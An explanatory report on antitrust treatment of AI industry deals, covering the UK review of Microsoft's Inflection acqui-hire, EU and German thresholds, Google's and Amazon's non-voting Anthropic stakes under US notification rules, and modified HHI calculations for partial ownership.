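The CMA could review the deal only if Microsoft had acquired an enterprise, which UK law defines as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". Microsoft argued that it had not. It said that employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft also said that it needed the license only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and that Inflection still controlled the future of Pi.

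The legal test comes from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the ferry company SeaFrance. The Court distinguished a business from "bare assets", which a buyer could assemble by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more from acquiring the parts together than it could have from acquiring them separately, and whether the extra benefit arose because Inflection had already been using them together.

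The CMA answered yes to both. Microsoft had obtained a team that already had projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The former Inflection staff had continued at least their consumer work inside Microsoft. The CMA also reasoned that AI models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless a capable team keeps developing them, so the team is the core of the business. It said the team and its know-how would have been enough without the license, which reinforced the conclusion.

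Inflection kept its product and users, which was Microsoft's best point, but a chatbot loses value quickly without its developers. The order of events also weakens Microsoft's claim that this was ordinary recruitment, because Inflection and its shareholders had to sign the waiver before Microsoft made any job offers. An employer that wants a few engineers does not usually negotiate a paid settlement with their company and its investors first.

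The CMA's guidance had already said that a transfer of employees alone might count as an enterprise, but the law firm Weil points out that the CMA had never applied this to an acqui-hire of this kind. UK law sets no minimum size for an enterprise, so a rival that recruits ten people from one research group could not easily tell from this decision whether the hiring counted as a merger.

### OpenAI's part in the share test

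Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the deal could qualify for merger review only under the share-of-supply test. That test requires the companies to have a combined share of at least 25 percent and the merger to increase the buyer's share.

The CMA measured market shares by UK visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024, the month before the deal, as estimated by the traffic analysis firm SimilarWeb. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had between 60 and 70 percent of the visits. Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had between 0 and 5 percent. Almost all of the combined share belonged to ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

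Copilot and Pi had a combined share of at most 10 percent. Without ChatGPT's share, the deal would have failed the share test on this measure, and the CMA would have needed a different one. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was not itself reviewed, but it allowed the CMA to review a later and much smaller deal.

Microsoft objected that its share could not have risen because it had not acquired Pi or any of Pi's users. The CMA still assigned Pi's February share to the team that moved, as the best available estimate of that team's strength in chatbots.

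### The change in HHI

The CMA published no HHI and gave only ranges for the shares, but these are enough to calculate a ceiling on the change in HHI. Taken at face value, a combined share of 70 percent and a Pi share of 5 percent give a ceiling of 2 × 65 × 5 = 650 points.

Pi was the tenth largest of the 14 chatbots, which allows a tighter limit on its share. The three largest, ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai, had shares of at least 60, 10 and 5 percent, leaving at most 25 percent for the rest. Six of the remaining chatbots were larger than Pi, so Pi had less than a seventh of that 25 percent, or under 3.6 percent.

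| How an analyst counts the firms | Microsoft's share before the deal | Share added | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is part of Microsoft and the team takes Pi's share with it | 60–70% | Under 3.6% | Under 475 |
| OpenAI is separate and the team takes Pi's share with it | 0–5% | Under 3.6% | Under 36 |
| Pi's share stays with Inflection | Either | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI counts as part of Microsoft, ChatGPT's share alone already put the HHI above 3,600. The deal would have met the American structural presumption if Pi had more than about 0.8 percent of visits, but the published range does not show whether it did. The deal would also have fallen outside every safe harbor in the European draft of April 2026, because the combined share exceeded 50 percent. If OpenAI is separate, the change in HHI is too small to meet the presumption, and the combined share of at most 10 percent puts the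 deal well inside the European safe harbor.

The last row of the table follows the facts most literally, because Pi's users stayed with Inflection until they chose to leave. Measuring shares by sales instead of visits would also bring the change in HHI close to zero, because Pi was free.

The traffic data behind these figures was also incomplete. SimilarWeb did not count visits through mobile apps or through other software, such as Copilot inside Microsoft's office programs, and the sample left out many small chatbots. The CMA thought the figures good enough to establish jurisdiction but gave them limited weight in assessing competition.

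### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA examined the global markets for consumer chatbots and for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which chatbots run. In each, it asked whether customers would suffer because Inflection no longer competed with Microsoft. In this first-phase review, a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition would have been enough to justify a longer investigation, but the CMA found none in either market.

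Pi's share of visits was small and flat in early 2024, while many rivals were growing. In its internal documents, Microsoft seldom mentioned Inflection but regularly tracked other competitors. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, meaning its ability to respond warmly and supportively, as the chatbot's main advantage. Most competitors knew little about this feature, and several said that other chatbots offered something similar. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA consulted saw nothing distinctive in its offer.

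The CMA treated the team as valuable enough to be a business, but found that it had no strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors. These findings can both be true because the first concerns whether the team continued Inflection's work, and the second whether that work had put pressure on Microsoft. The reported price of $650 million is harder to reconcile with a weak competitor, but Microsoft may have been paying for what Suleyman's team could do with Microsoft's money and computing capacity, which Inflection could not match.

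The CMA's forecast of Inflection's future is the least certain part of its analysis. Competitors praised Inflection's engineers and managers but gave the CMA no evidence on whether Pi could have improved or become a stronger rival. The CMA relied on the difficulties Inflection had already faced, and it redacted many of these from the published text.

### Could the market be the one for AI researchers?

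Both markets the CMA considered were for products, although Microsoft said it had wanted Inflection's people and had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. A merger between employers can harm workers in much the same way as a merger between sellers harms customers, by leaving them with fewer competing firms to choose from. Economists call an employer's power to hold down pay monopsony power. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025) cites an article by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, whose title applies the idea to this type of deal.

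To build an HHI of employers, an analyst defines a labor market by skill and location, such as people who can train large AI models and would work in the San Francisco area. The analyst then squares each firm's share of employment, pay or recent hires, instead of its share of sales, and adds the results.

The Cournot argument for the change in HHI carries over. Write w for the wage, m for the revenue that one more worker brings in, s for a firm's share of employment as a fraction, and η for the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when the wage rises by 1 percent. An employer that maximizes its profit hires up to the point where

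m − w = sw/η

A larger employer pays workers further below what they bring in, because each extra hire raises the wage of everyone it already employs. If employers with shares a and b merge, the wage stays the same only if the merger makes their workers more productive by an amount equal to 2ab/η times total pay in the market.

In one respect, this index would suit the Inflection deal better than an index of chatbots, because the staff did move to Microsoft. But the result would depend heavily on who counts as a suitable researcher. Suppose 5,000 people qualify, of whom Microsoft employs 500 and Inflection 50. The firms' shares are 10 and 1 percent, and the HHI rises by 20. If only 500 people have the necessary experience and each firm employs 50 of them, each has a 10 percent share and the HHI rises by 200. These numbers are invented, and either definition might be reasonable.

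The US agencies' 2023 guidelines would allow such a case, because they cover mergers between competing employers as well as competing sellers. The agencies point out that changing jobs is slow and costly, and that concentration may be a concern at lower levels among buyers than among sellers. They also do not accept lower prices for customers as compensation for harm to workers. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines covered buyer power only in general terms, and the Commission included labor markets in its 2025 consultation on replacing them. The HHI levels in its April 2026 draft concern competition between sellers, so officials could apply them to employers only by analogy.

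An agency would struggle to defend the figure in court. Employers do not publish how many leading researchers they have, job titles differ between firms, and much of the pay is in stock. Ordinary hiring also changes the index. If Microsoft had hired the same 50 people from 50 different companies, its share of employment would have risen just as much.

Senior researchers are also unusually mobile. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, 2026). Two months later, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found a start-up (IBTimes UK, *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years*, 2026). A move like Shazeer's makes employment shares outdated. Dean's departure suggests that some researchers can leave the established employers altogether, which raises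 η and reduces the harm that a given HHI implies.

However, the options open to two famous scientists are poor evidence of those open to an ordinary engineer. Dean's start-up may also not be a fully independent employer, because Google's parent company is backing it. The CMA did find that AI developers competed hard for skilled staff by offering large pay packages, so this deal alone is unlikely to have reduced workers' bargaining power, but a long series of such deals could.

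### The German domestic-operations test

According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, Germany's Bundeskartellamt had not considered itself able to review cases of direct hiring until the Inflection deal. It changed its position on 29 November 2024, concluding in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a de facto takeover.

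The deal did not meet the German turnover thresholds, apparently even with all of Inflection's turnover counted. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) infers that the German competition authority counted all of it because it regarded the staff and the agreements as the company's entire competitive potential.

Germany also has a deal-value threshold, which its legislators designed for purchases of young companies with high prices and low sales. Microsoft had paid more than the required €400 million. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and the Bundeskartellamt found that Pi had too few German users. It closed the case without assessing competition. Its president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed counting a target's potential or future German operations, according to the law firm Noerr.

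### Illumina-Grail and the lapsed EU referral

The deal was also too small by turnover for the European Commission to review on its own authority. However, Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition in their territory. The European Commission (2024) concluded in July that the deal qualified and then invited such requests, which seven states submitted.

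The Commission readily classified the deal as a merger. It considered that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while Inflection had moved to a different business. The CMA reasoned similarly.

The requests failed because of a dispute over Illumina's plan to buy Grail. Illumina, a genetic analysis company, announced the plan in September 2020. Grail was developing blood tests for the early detection of cancer and had no turnover anywhere in the world. The deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state, but the Commission encouraged national authorities to refer the deal to it, and France and five other countries did.

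On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to accept those referrals. *Illumina-Grail merger* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that a national authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. The Court stressed that companies must be able to work out easily whether they need approval, and from whom. It rejected the lower court's view that Article 22 was a "corrective mechanism" for important mergers that the thresholds miss.

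None of the seven states could review the Inflection deal under its own rules, and all of them withdrew. The European Commission announced on 18 September, a day before its deadline, that it would take no decision.

The Dutch authority, the ACM, said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it regretted the outcome. It had feared that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative new entrant, and it asked for the power to call in deals below the thresholds. It also said that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, whereas the CMA had found little growth in early 2024. A full EU investigation could have tested which account better reflected Inflection's prospects.

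Under the judgment, a member state cannot refer a deal that falls below its own merger thresholds. Luxembourg has no thresholds because it is the only member state without a merger control regime. In July 2025, the EU's General Court held that Luxembourg can still make referrals, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025). The case, *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*, concerned the purchase of a drinks company.

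### Where each review ended

The UK cleared the deal after assessing its effects on competition. The deal did not meet the review thresholds in Germany or the EU, so officials there never reached the stage where they might have calculated an HHI.

Pi had few users, but British law requires only that a merger add something to a share above 25 percent, so the CMA could review the deal. Pi's weakness then helped Microsoft win clearance. In Germany, the same weakness prevented a review. German and EU officials might well have agreed with the CMA, which had examined global markets and found no concern, but under their thresholds, Microsoft did not have to persuade them.

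## Google's and Amazon's non-voting stakes in Anthropic

Google and Amazon together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, and both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. Neither can vote its shares. The US duty to report large share purchases applies only to voting shares, so both companies could invest billions of dollars without notifying the competition agencies. British officials looked at the two investments in 2024 and found they had no power to review either.

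### What the two investors own

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the exact holdings public. Before that, the best evidence on Google's stake came from filings that Anthropic had submitted in an antitrust case against Google. The New York Times obtained the filings and reported a 14 percent stake, as Siegler recounts in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*. Google's contract capped the stake at 15 percent and gave Google no votes, board seat or board observer, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*.

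Both investors committed far more money in April 2026. Amazon announced $5 billion and up to $20 billion more, and days later Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later, according to Axios (*Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*). Google can tie its further $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

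*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites stakes of 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google from the final prospectus. Those percentages exclude 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters had bought all of them, which lowers the stakes to about 14.5 and 13.3 percent.

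| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Invested before April 2026 | More than $3 billion | About $8 billion |
| Committed in April 2026 | $10 billion, plus up to $30 billion | $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion |
| Total paid in, including at the listing | About $33 billion | About $18 billion |
| Shares after the listing | 1.77 billion | 1.94 billion |
| Share of the company | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Votes | None | None |

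Google's total includes $10 billion of shares bought at the listing price of $83. The purchase reduced the money available to Anthropic under a separate Google financing facility by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Six other suppliers bought shares on the same terms, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion despite its large stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

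Amazon has a claim on many more shares than it holds. It made part of its investment through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that notes with a face value of $6.2 billion entitled Amazon to 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Amazon received only 293 million of those shares at the listing, because the contract stops conversion when its ownership reaches 12 percent. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of the company.

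Amazon's 14.5 percent is above the 12 percent cap, so the contract presumably measures ownership against a larger number of shares. The widest count in the prospectus, which includes employees' options and other shares Anthropic has yet to issue, would put Amazon's current holding at about 10.7 percent. Amazon could have waived the cap for the listing but chose not to. The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay any unconverted notes in cash at maturity.

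Google and Amazon both hold Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this class has the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Even Class A shareholders have limited power, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of the general votes, and a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

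### Why the purchases need no US notification

When the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies to a deal, both sides must notify the agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. In 2026, the Act can apply once a buyer would hold more than $133.9 million of the target's voting securities and assets. The size of the two companies also matters, but only for holdings of up to about $535 million.

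Google's purchase at the listing was about 75 times the $133.9 million threshold. It stayed outside the duty because of the kind of shares Google bought:

1. **The shares have no votes.** The rules define a voting security as one that lets its holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion. Google's $10 billion of non-voting stock therefore counts as zero toward the threshold.
2. **Google cannot turn them into votes for itself.** Investors may buy convertible securities without notifying anyone, but if the securities convert into voting shares, the conversion counts as a new acquisition and may require a filing. Google's shares gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer takes them. That buyer would then have to check whether it needed to file.
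3. **Amazon's notes convert into the same stock.** Amazon can exchange its loans for more than a billion additional shares and still hold no votes, so the conversion does not trigger the duty either.

The Act also exempts passive investors, who may acquire up to 10 percent of a company's voting securities at any price without filing if they buy solely for investment and do not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Google and Amazon do not need this exemption and would probably not qualify for it, though commentators sometimes assume that large technology firms rely on it for their AI stakes.

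If all Class N shares could vote, the founders' 50.1 percent would still leave Google with less than 7 percent of the general votes and Amazon with a little over 7 percent, so the 10 percent limit might not disqualify them. Their competition with Anthropic would be a bigger obstacle. The FTC has said since 1978 that competing with a company may be inconsistent with buying its shares solely for investment. Google would therefore have had good reason to file before its $10 billion purchase if the shares had carried votes.

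The Next Web suggests that Google's stake was capped at 15 percent to avoid merger review thresholds. This explanation makes more sense for the UK where, under its guidance, the CMA may examine a shareholding of 15 percent or more for material influence. It cannot be right for the US notification rules, which contain no 15 percent threshold and would exempt a 40 percent stake in Class N stock just as readily.

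The agencies can still sue without a filing, but they get no waiting period or documents from the buyer, and they may learn of the deal from the press. For three years, outsiders had to estimate Amazon's percentage stake from its accounts. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, June 2026) could give only a range, the "mid-to-high teens".

### The expanded form and the Texas ruling

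In October 2024, the FTC adopted a longer form to make notifications more informative. The form took effect in February 2025. Companies had to explain why they wanted the deal and describe the products on which they competed and any supply relationship between them. Buyers had to list certain officers and directors who also served at businesses in the target's industry. Both sides had to submit documents about the deal and some of the regular reports on competition that their chief executives and boards had received.

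This would have been useful evidence for a purchase like Google's, because Google would have had to describe the competition between Claude and its own Gemini models, and the chips and cloud capacity it supplies to Anthropic. But companies fill in the form only when they must notify, so the new version could not have revealed anything about a non-voting stake.

The FTC's 2023 draft of the merger notification form would have required companies to identify holders of non-voting securities, creditors and board observers who might influence them. Anthropic might then have had to name Google and Amazon when it reported its own acquisitions. The FTC dropped this requirement from the final form after businesses objected to the burden.

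The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged what remained. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026. The Act allows the FTC to demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. Kernodle held that the FTC had to show that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, and that it had not done so.

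The FTC had estimated that the new form would add an average of 68 hours to each filing. Kernodle ruled that the agency had not substantiated its claim that the extra information would expose illegal mergers the old form missed. He also found that it had not adequately considered cheaper alternatives, such as asking for more information only in deals that raised questions. A federal appeals court refused in March to suspend the ruling, and the agencies went back to the old form.

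The reasoning is somewhat persuasive, since most reported mergers are harmless and every filer would have borne the cost. But it also puts the FTC in an awkward position, because an agency can hardly count the illegal deals it failed to notice. The ruling concerned the contents of the form, not which share purchases companies have to report, so Google's and Amazon's stakes would have remained exempt even if the FTC had won.

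### Two British decisions on different grounds

The CMA cleared both partnerships in 2024 without assessing their effect on competition. Amazon's investment met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test, and Google's investment did not give Google enough influence over Anthropic to qualify for merger review.

In its decision on Amazon, dated 27 September 2024, the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time, and that Amazon and Anthropic together supplied less than 25 percent of any relevant product or service. These findings ended the case, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic's policy.

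On 19 November 2024, the CMA decided that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board rights. Anthropic also had a second large cloud supplier and investor, Amazon, which made it harder to argue that Anthropic depended on Google as OpenAI had once depended on Microsoft.

The decision on Amazon has become outdated much faster than the one on Google. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If only 1 percent of that came from British customers, it would be about $330 million, far above even the current UK threshold of £100 million. The decision on Google does not depend on sales, so Anthropic's growth alone does not undermine it.

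The CMA still could not reopen the Amazon case just because Anthropic had grown. It would need a new event, such as Amazon gaining material influence for the first time through its 2026 investments. Amazon could argue that any influence it has dates from 2023 or 2024, when Anthropic was too small to qualify for review. Microsoft benefited from the same timing problem with OpenAI.

### AI stakes in the Google search case

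Google came closest to losing its stake in a case about search engines. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. In November, the Department of Justice and a group of states asked Mehta, as a remedy, to make Google sell its interests in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, which would have included its shares in Anthropic.

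The reasoning was that people increasingly ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so a search monopolist that owned part of a chatbot developer might be able to weaken a threat to its monopoly. But a forced sale could have hurt the developer by putting a large block of its shares on the market and removing an investor that could supply money and chips. Anthropic opposed the proposal.

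In March 2025, the Department of Justice dropped its request for a forced sale, saying that a sale could have unintended consequences in a developing field. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. This requirement could have covered purchases of non-voting shares, which would have partly filled the gap in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, but it would have applied only to Google, not to Amazon.

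Mehta issued his decision on remedies in September 2025 and the final judgment in December. The main remedies restrict Google's contracts for distributing its search engine and AI products and require it to share some search data with competitors. They do not require Google to sell its AI stakes or give advance notice of AI investments. Google committed another $10 billion to Anthropic four months after the judgment. Both sides have appealed.

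In his September opinion, Mehta found that AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. He preferred milder remedies partly because investors were willing to fund those companies, though some of the funding had come from Google.

### Did the investments create a rival?

The best defense of these stakes is that Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor without them, because training large models requires enormous spending before any sales. According to The Next Web, Google invested its first $300 million in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $5 billion. Amazon began investing the same year. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in January 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. Customers gained another strong supplier of AI models, one that competes with Google and Amazon.

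Google's and Amazon's investments left Anthropic under its founders' control, whereas a merger would have removed it as a competitor. They also gave it two competing suppliers, which may have kept it from depending on either one. An HHI calculated with each company counted separately could even have fallen as Anthropic took customers from larger firms.

This defense is stronger for the early rounds than for recent ones. By 2026, Anthropic had many other potential investors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic turned down venture capital offers valuing it at $800 billion or more because it preferred investors who could also supply computing capacity. Its public share sale in November raised $93.5 billion, more than nine times what Google paid for shares at the same time. Anthropic did need chips and data centers on a scale that few companies can provide, but those companies can sell it capacity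 without owning a stake in it.

The main worry is that Google and Amazon may compete less hard with a company whose profits they share. Suppose Gemini and Claude are competing for a customer who would bring either seller $100 of profit. If Google wins, it earns $100 but loses $13.30, its 13.3 percent share of the profit Anthropic would have made, for a net gain of $86.70. Google still has a strong reason to compete, though a slightly weaker one than if it had no stake.

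Google's commercial ties to Anthropic could weaken that reason further. Google and Amazon keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds, and these sales accounted for about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $230 billion on the two companies' computing services. If a customer Google wins from Anthropic would otherwise have brought Google another $20 of profit through fees and computing sales, Google's net gain from winning that customer would fall to $66.70. The $20 is invented, but the example shows how a commercial contract can reduce Google's gain more than its shares do.

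An investor without votes in Anthropic can still charge more for its own models or improve them more slowly. The notification rules focus on the investor's power over the target, but the risk here comes from how the investor runs its own business. Anthropic's incentives are different, because it owns no part of Google or Amazon and loses nothing when it takes their customers.

There is some evidence that Google still competes hard with Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind assembled a "strike team" to catch up with Claude in coding, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had warned about the gap. Google would have less reason to assemble such a team if it were content to profit from Claude's success. Still, the team's existence does not show how Google sets its prices or how much it would have spent on Gemini without the stake. Amazon is harder to judge because its Nova models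 are less prominent and it has separately committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI.

Anthropic acknowledges conflicts of interest in its prospectus. Lichtenberg reports that the company says cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may favor "competitors in which they have invested" when they allocate computing capacity. FTC staff had warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Removing an investor's voting rights does little to limit this access, because the investor gets the information as a supplier and reseller.

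On the public evidence, the early investments probably increased competition by helping Anthropic survive and grow. It is harder to tell whether the much larger stakes of 2026 now weaken competition. To find out, the agencies would need Google's and Amazon's internal documents about pricing and product plans, which they can demand in an investigation but did not receive automatically when the companies bought their shares.

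## Counting partial ownership in the concentration index

Google's shares in Anthropic entitle it to part of the profit when Claude wins a customer, but give it no vote on how Anthropic runs its business. The ordinary HHI can't represent such a stake. An analyst has to count the two companies either as separate firms, which leaves the index unchanged, or as one firm, which raises it by 2ab, where a and b are their market shares.

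If an investor with 20 percent of a market buys a 14 percent stake in a developer with another 30 percent of the market, the HHI rises by zero if the two are counted as separate firms and by 1,200 points if they are counted as one. Zero is too low if the investor now has a reason to compete less hard, and 1,200 is too high if the developer still sets its own prices. The modified HHI can produce figures in between, but the analyst must first decide how much control the stake brings, and the result is very sensitive to that decision.

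### The formula and where it comes from

Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop devised a modified HHI in 1986 to analyze joint ventures between competitors. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, extended it to other ownership patterns. They distinguished financial interest (the right to part of a company's profits) from control (the power to influence its decisions). A full merger transfers both, but a minority stake may transfer them in very different proportions.

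In the notation of *A Simple Index of Common Ownership* (2019), the formula uses these quantities:

- sⱼ is firm j's market share, in percent.
- βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm k's equity, and so of its profits, that belongs to owner i.
- γᵢⱼ is owner i's share of the control over firm j, meaning the weight that firm j's managers give to that owner's interests. The control shares in each firm add up to 1.

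From these, an analyst calculates wⱼₖ, the value that firm j's managers place on a dollar of firm k's profit when a dollar of their own firm's profit counts as 1:

wⱼₖ = (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over all the owners. The top of the fraction is what firm j's owners receive from a dollar earned at firm k, weighted by their control over firm j. The bottom is what they receive from a dollar earned at firm j itself. The index is then

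modified HHI = Σⱼ sⱼ² + Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ sⱼ sₖ, where k ≠ j

The first sum is the ordinary HHI. The second adds a term for every pair of firms in which one has a reason to care about the other's profits.

This formula follows from the same Cournot model as the 2ab rule, in which a firm that ignores its rivals' profits produces until P − c = sP/ε. Its extra output lowers the market price, which costs its rivals money too. A firm that shares in a rival's profits takes part of that cost into account and stops producing sooner, at

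P − cⱼ = (sⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ sₖ)P/ε

with the shares written as fractions. Multiplying each firm's margin by its market share and adding the results gives the average margin in the market. As a fraction of the price, it equals the modified HHI, divided by 10,000, over ε.

For an investor (firm 1, with share a) and a developer (firm 2, with share b), the added term is (w₁₂ + w₂₁)ab, where the weights measure how much each firm values the other's profit relative to its own. If each firm values the other's profit as much as its own, both weights are 1 and the term is 2ab, the change in HHI from a merger. If neither firm places any value on the other's profit, the term is zero.

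### A 14 percent stake under three degrees of control

In the earlier example, the investor has 20 percent of the market and the developer has 30 percent. The investor's managers count each dollar of the developer's profit as 14 cents, so w₁₂ is 0.14 however much control the stake brings. The investor's control affects only w₂₁, the weight that the developer's managers give to the investor's profit.

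If the investor has **no control**, the developer's managers ignore it, so w₂₁ is zero. Economists call this a silent stake. It adds 0.14 × 20 × 30 = 84 points to the index.

**Control in proportion to equity.** Suppose one other owner holds the remaining 86 percent, and the developer's managers weight the two owners' interests by their holdings. A dollar of the investor's profit counts as 0.14, because the investor keeps all of it but has 14 percent of the control. A dollar of the developer's own profit counts as 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.759, because each owner receives only part of it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives w₂₁ = 0.184, which adds another 111 points, for a total of 195.

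**Full control.** If the developer's managers consider only the investor's interests, they count a dollar of the investor's profit as 1 and a dollar of the developer's profit as 0.14. w₂₁ is then 1/0.14, or 7.14, which adds 4,286 points to the original 84, for a total of about 4,370.

| Assumption | w₁₂ | w₂₁ | Points added | Compared with 100, 150 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, ordinary HHI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below all |
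| Silent stake | 0.14 | 0 | 84 | Below all |
| Proportional control, one other owner | 0.14 | 0.184 | 195 | Above 100 and 150, below 200 |
| Full control | 0.14 | 7.14 | 4,370 | Above all |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | Above all |

The last column uses the current US threshold, the main European one and the US threshold from 2010. Authorities wrote these for mergers, so exceeding one with a modified HHI has no legal effect. They are still a reasonable comparison because the added points translate, as in a merger, into the cost saving needed to keep the price from rising. With an elasticity of 1.5, the silent stake requires a saving of 0.56 percent of the market's sales, or 2.8 percent of the investor's revenue. As a share of revenue, this is slightly more than a merged firm would need to save after combining firms with market shares of 29 and 2 percent, a merger the US agencies presume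 unlawful.

A silent stake of 16.7 percent would have reached 100 points in this market. The 14 percent stake would also have reached 100 points if the investor had just over 2 percent of the control. To apply the American threshold strictly, an agency would therefore have to measure very small amounts of influence.

### Why full control through a small stake can score above a merger

After a full merger, the owner bears all the losses of both businesses. An investor that controls a developer through a 14 percent stake bears only 14 percent of the developer's losses but keeps all the gains at its own business.

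Suppose a price increase would cost the developer $1 of profit but earn the investor 50 cents by sending customers to the investor's product. An independent developer would not raise the price, and neither would a merged firm, because it would lose 50 cents overall. The controlling investor would raise it, because its share of the developer's loss is only 14 cents and it gains 50. The other shareholders would bear the remaining 86 cents of the loss.

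The ranking is therefore economically sound, but an investor would rarely succeed at this, because the other owners can sue or replace the managers, and customers may leave for a third supplier. The formula also gives absurd results when the stake is very small. Full control through a 5 percent stake would add 12,030 points in the same market, although a monopoly has an HHI of only 10,000. At such weights, the controlling investor would rather close the developer than run it, and the equation no longer applies because it assumes that both firms keep selling.

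Proportional control causes a less obvious problem, because the total depends on how the other owners divide their shares. If an investor holds 14 percent and a single owner holds the other 86 percent, the total is 195. It rises to 982 if ten equal owners hold the 86 percent, and to about 3,200 if a hundred do. This is partly reasonable, since a large shareholder surrounded by small ones may well get its way. But unless the analyst overrides it, the formula gives the investor the same influence when the founders have special voting shares. At Anthropic, Google's shares carry no votes and the founders' company has a majority of the general votes, so the silent case is the obvious starting point.

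Even that case leaves out commercial contracts. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Suppose the investor in the example also earned 20 cents in fees and computing sales for every dollar of the developer's profit. Its managers would then value that dollar at 34 cents, and the silent term would rise from 84 to 204. The 20 cents is invented, but an index based only on shareholdings could miss more than half the effect.

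### One investor in two competing developers

An investor can also link two developers without selling any models itself. Suppose it owns 14 percent of each, and they have 20 and 30 percent of the market. Neither developer owns part of the other, so neither has its own incentive to protect the other's profits. Any effect on competition has to come from the investor's influence over their managers.

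| Investor's influence | Points added |
|---|---|
| None at either developer | 0 |
| Proportional, with one other owner at each | 31 |
| Proportional, with 100 equal other owners at each | 871 |
| Full control of one, none at the other | 600 |
| Full control of both | 1,200 |

The full-control result is the same as for a merger because the investor owns the same percentage of each developer and so values their profits equally. If it owned 14 percent of one and 27 percent of the other, and controlled both, the total would be 1,468. It would want to move customers toward the developer it owned more of.

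Votes therefore matter much more here than they did for a silent stake in a direct competitor. An investor with no influence over either developer adds nothing to the index, although it might still pass information between them. An investor that also sells models adds a further term to the index for each stake, even without votes, because it decides how hard its own business competes. Microsoft and Amazon are both investors of this kind, and each has committed money to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

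### What share of the market does each developer have?

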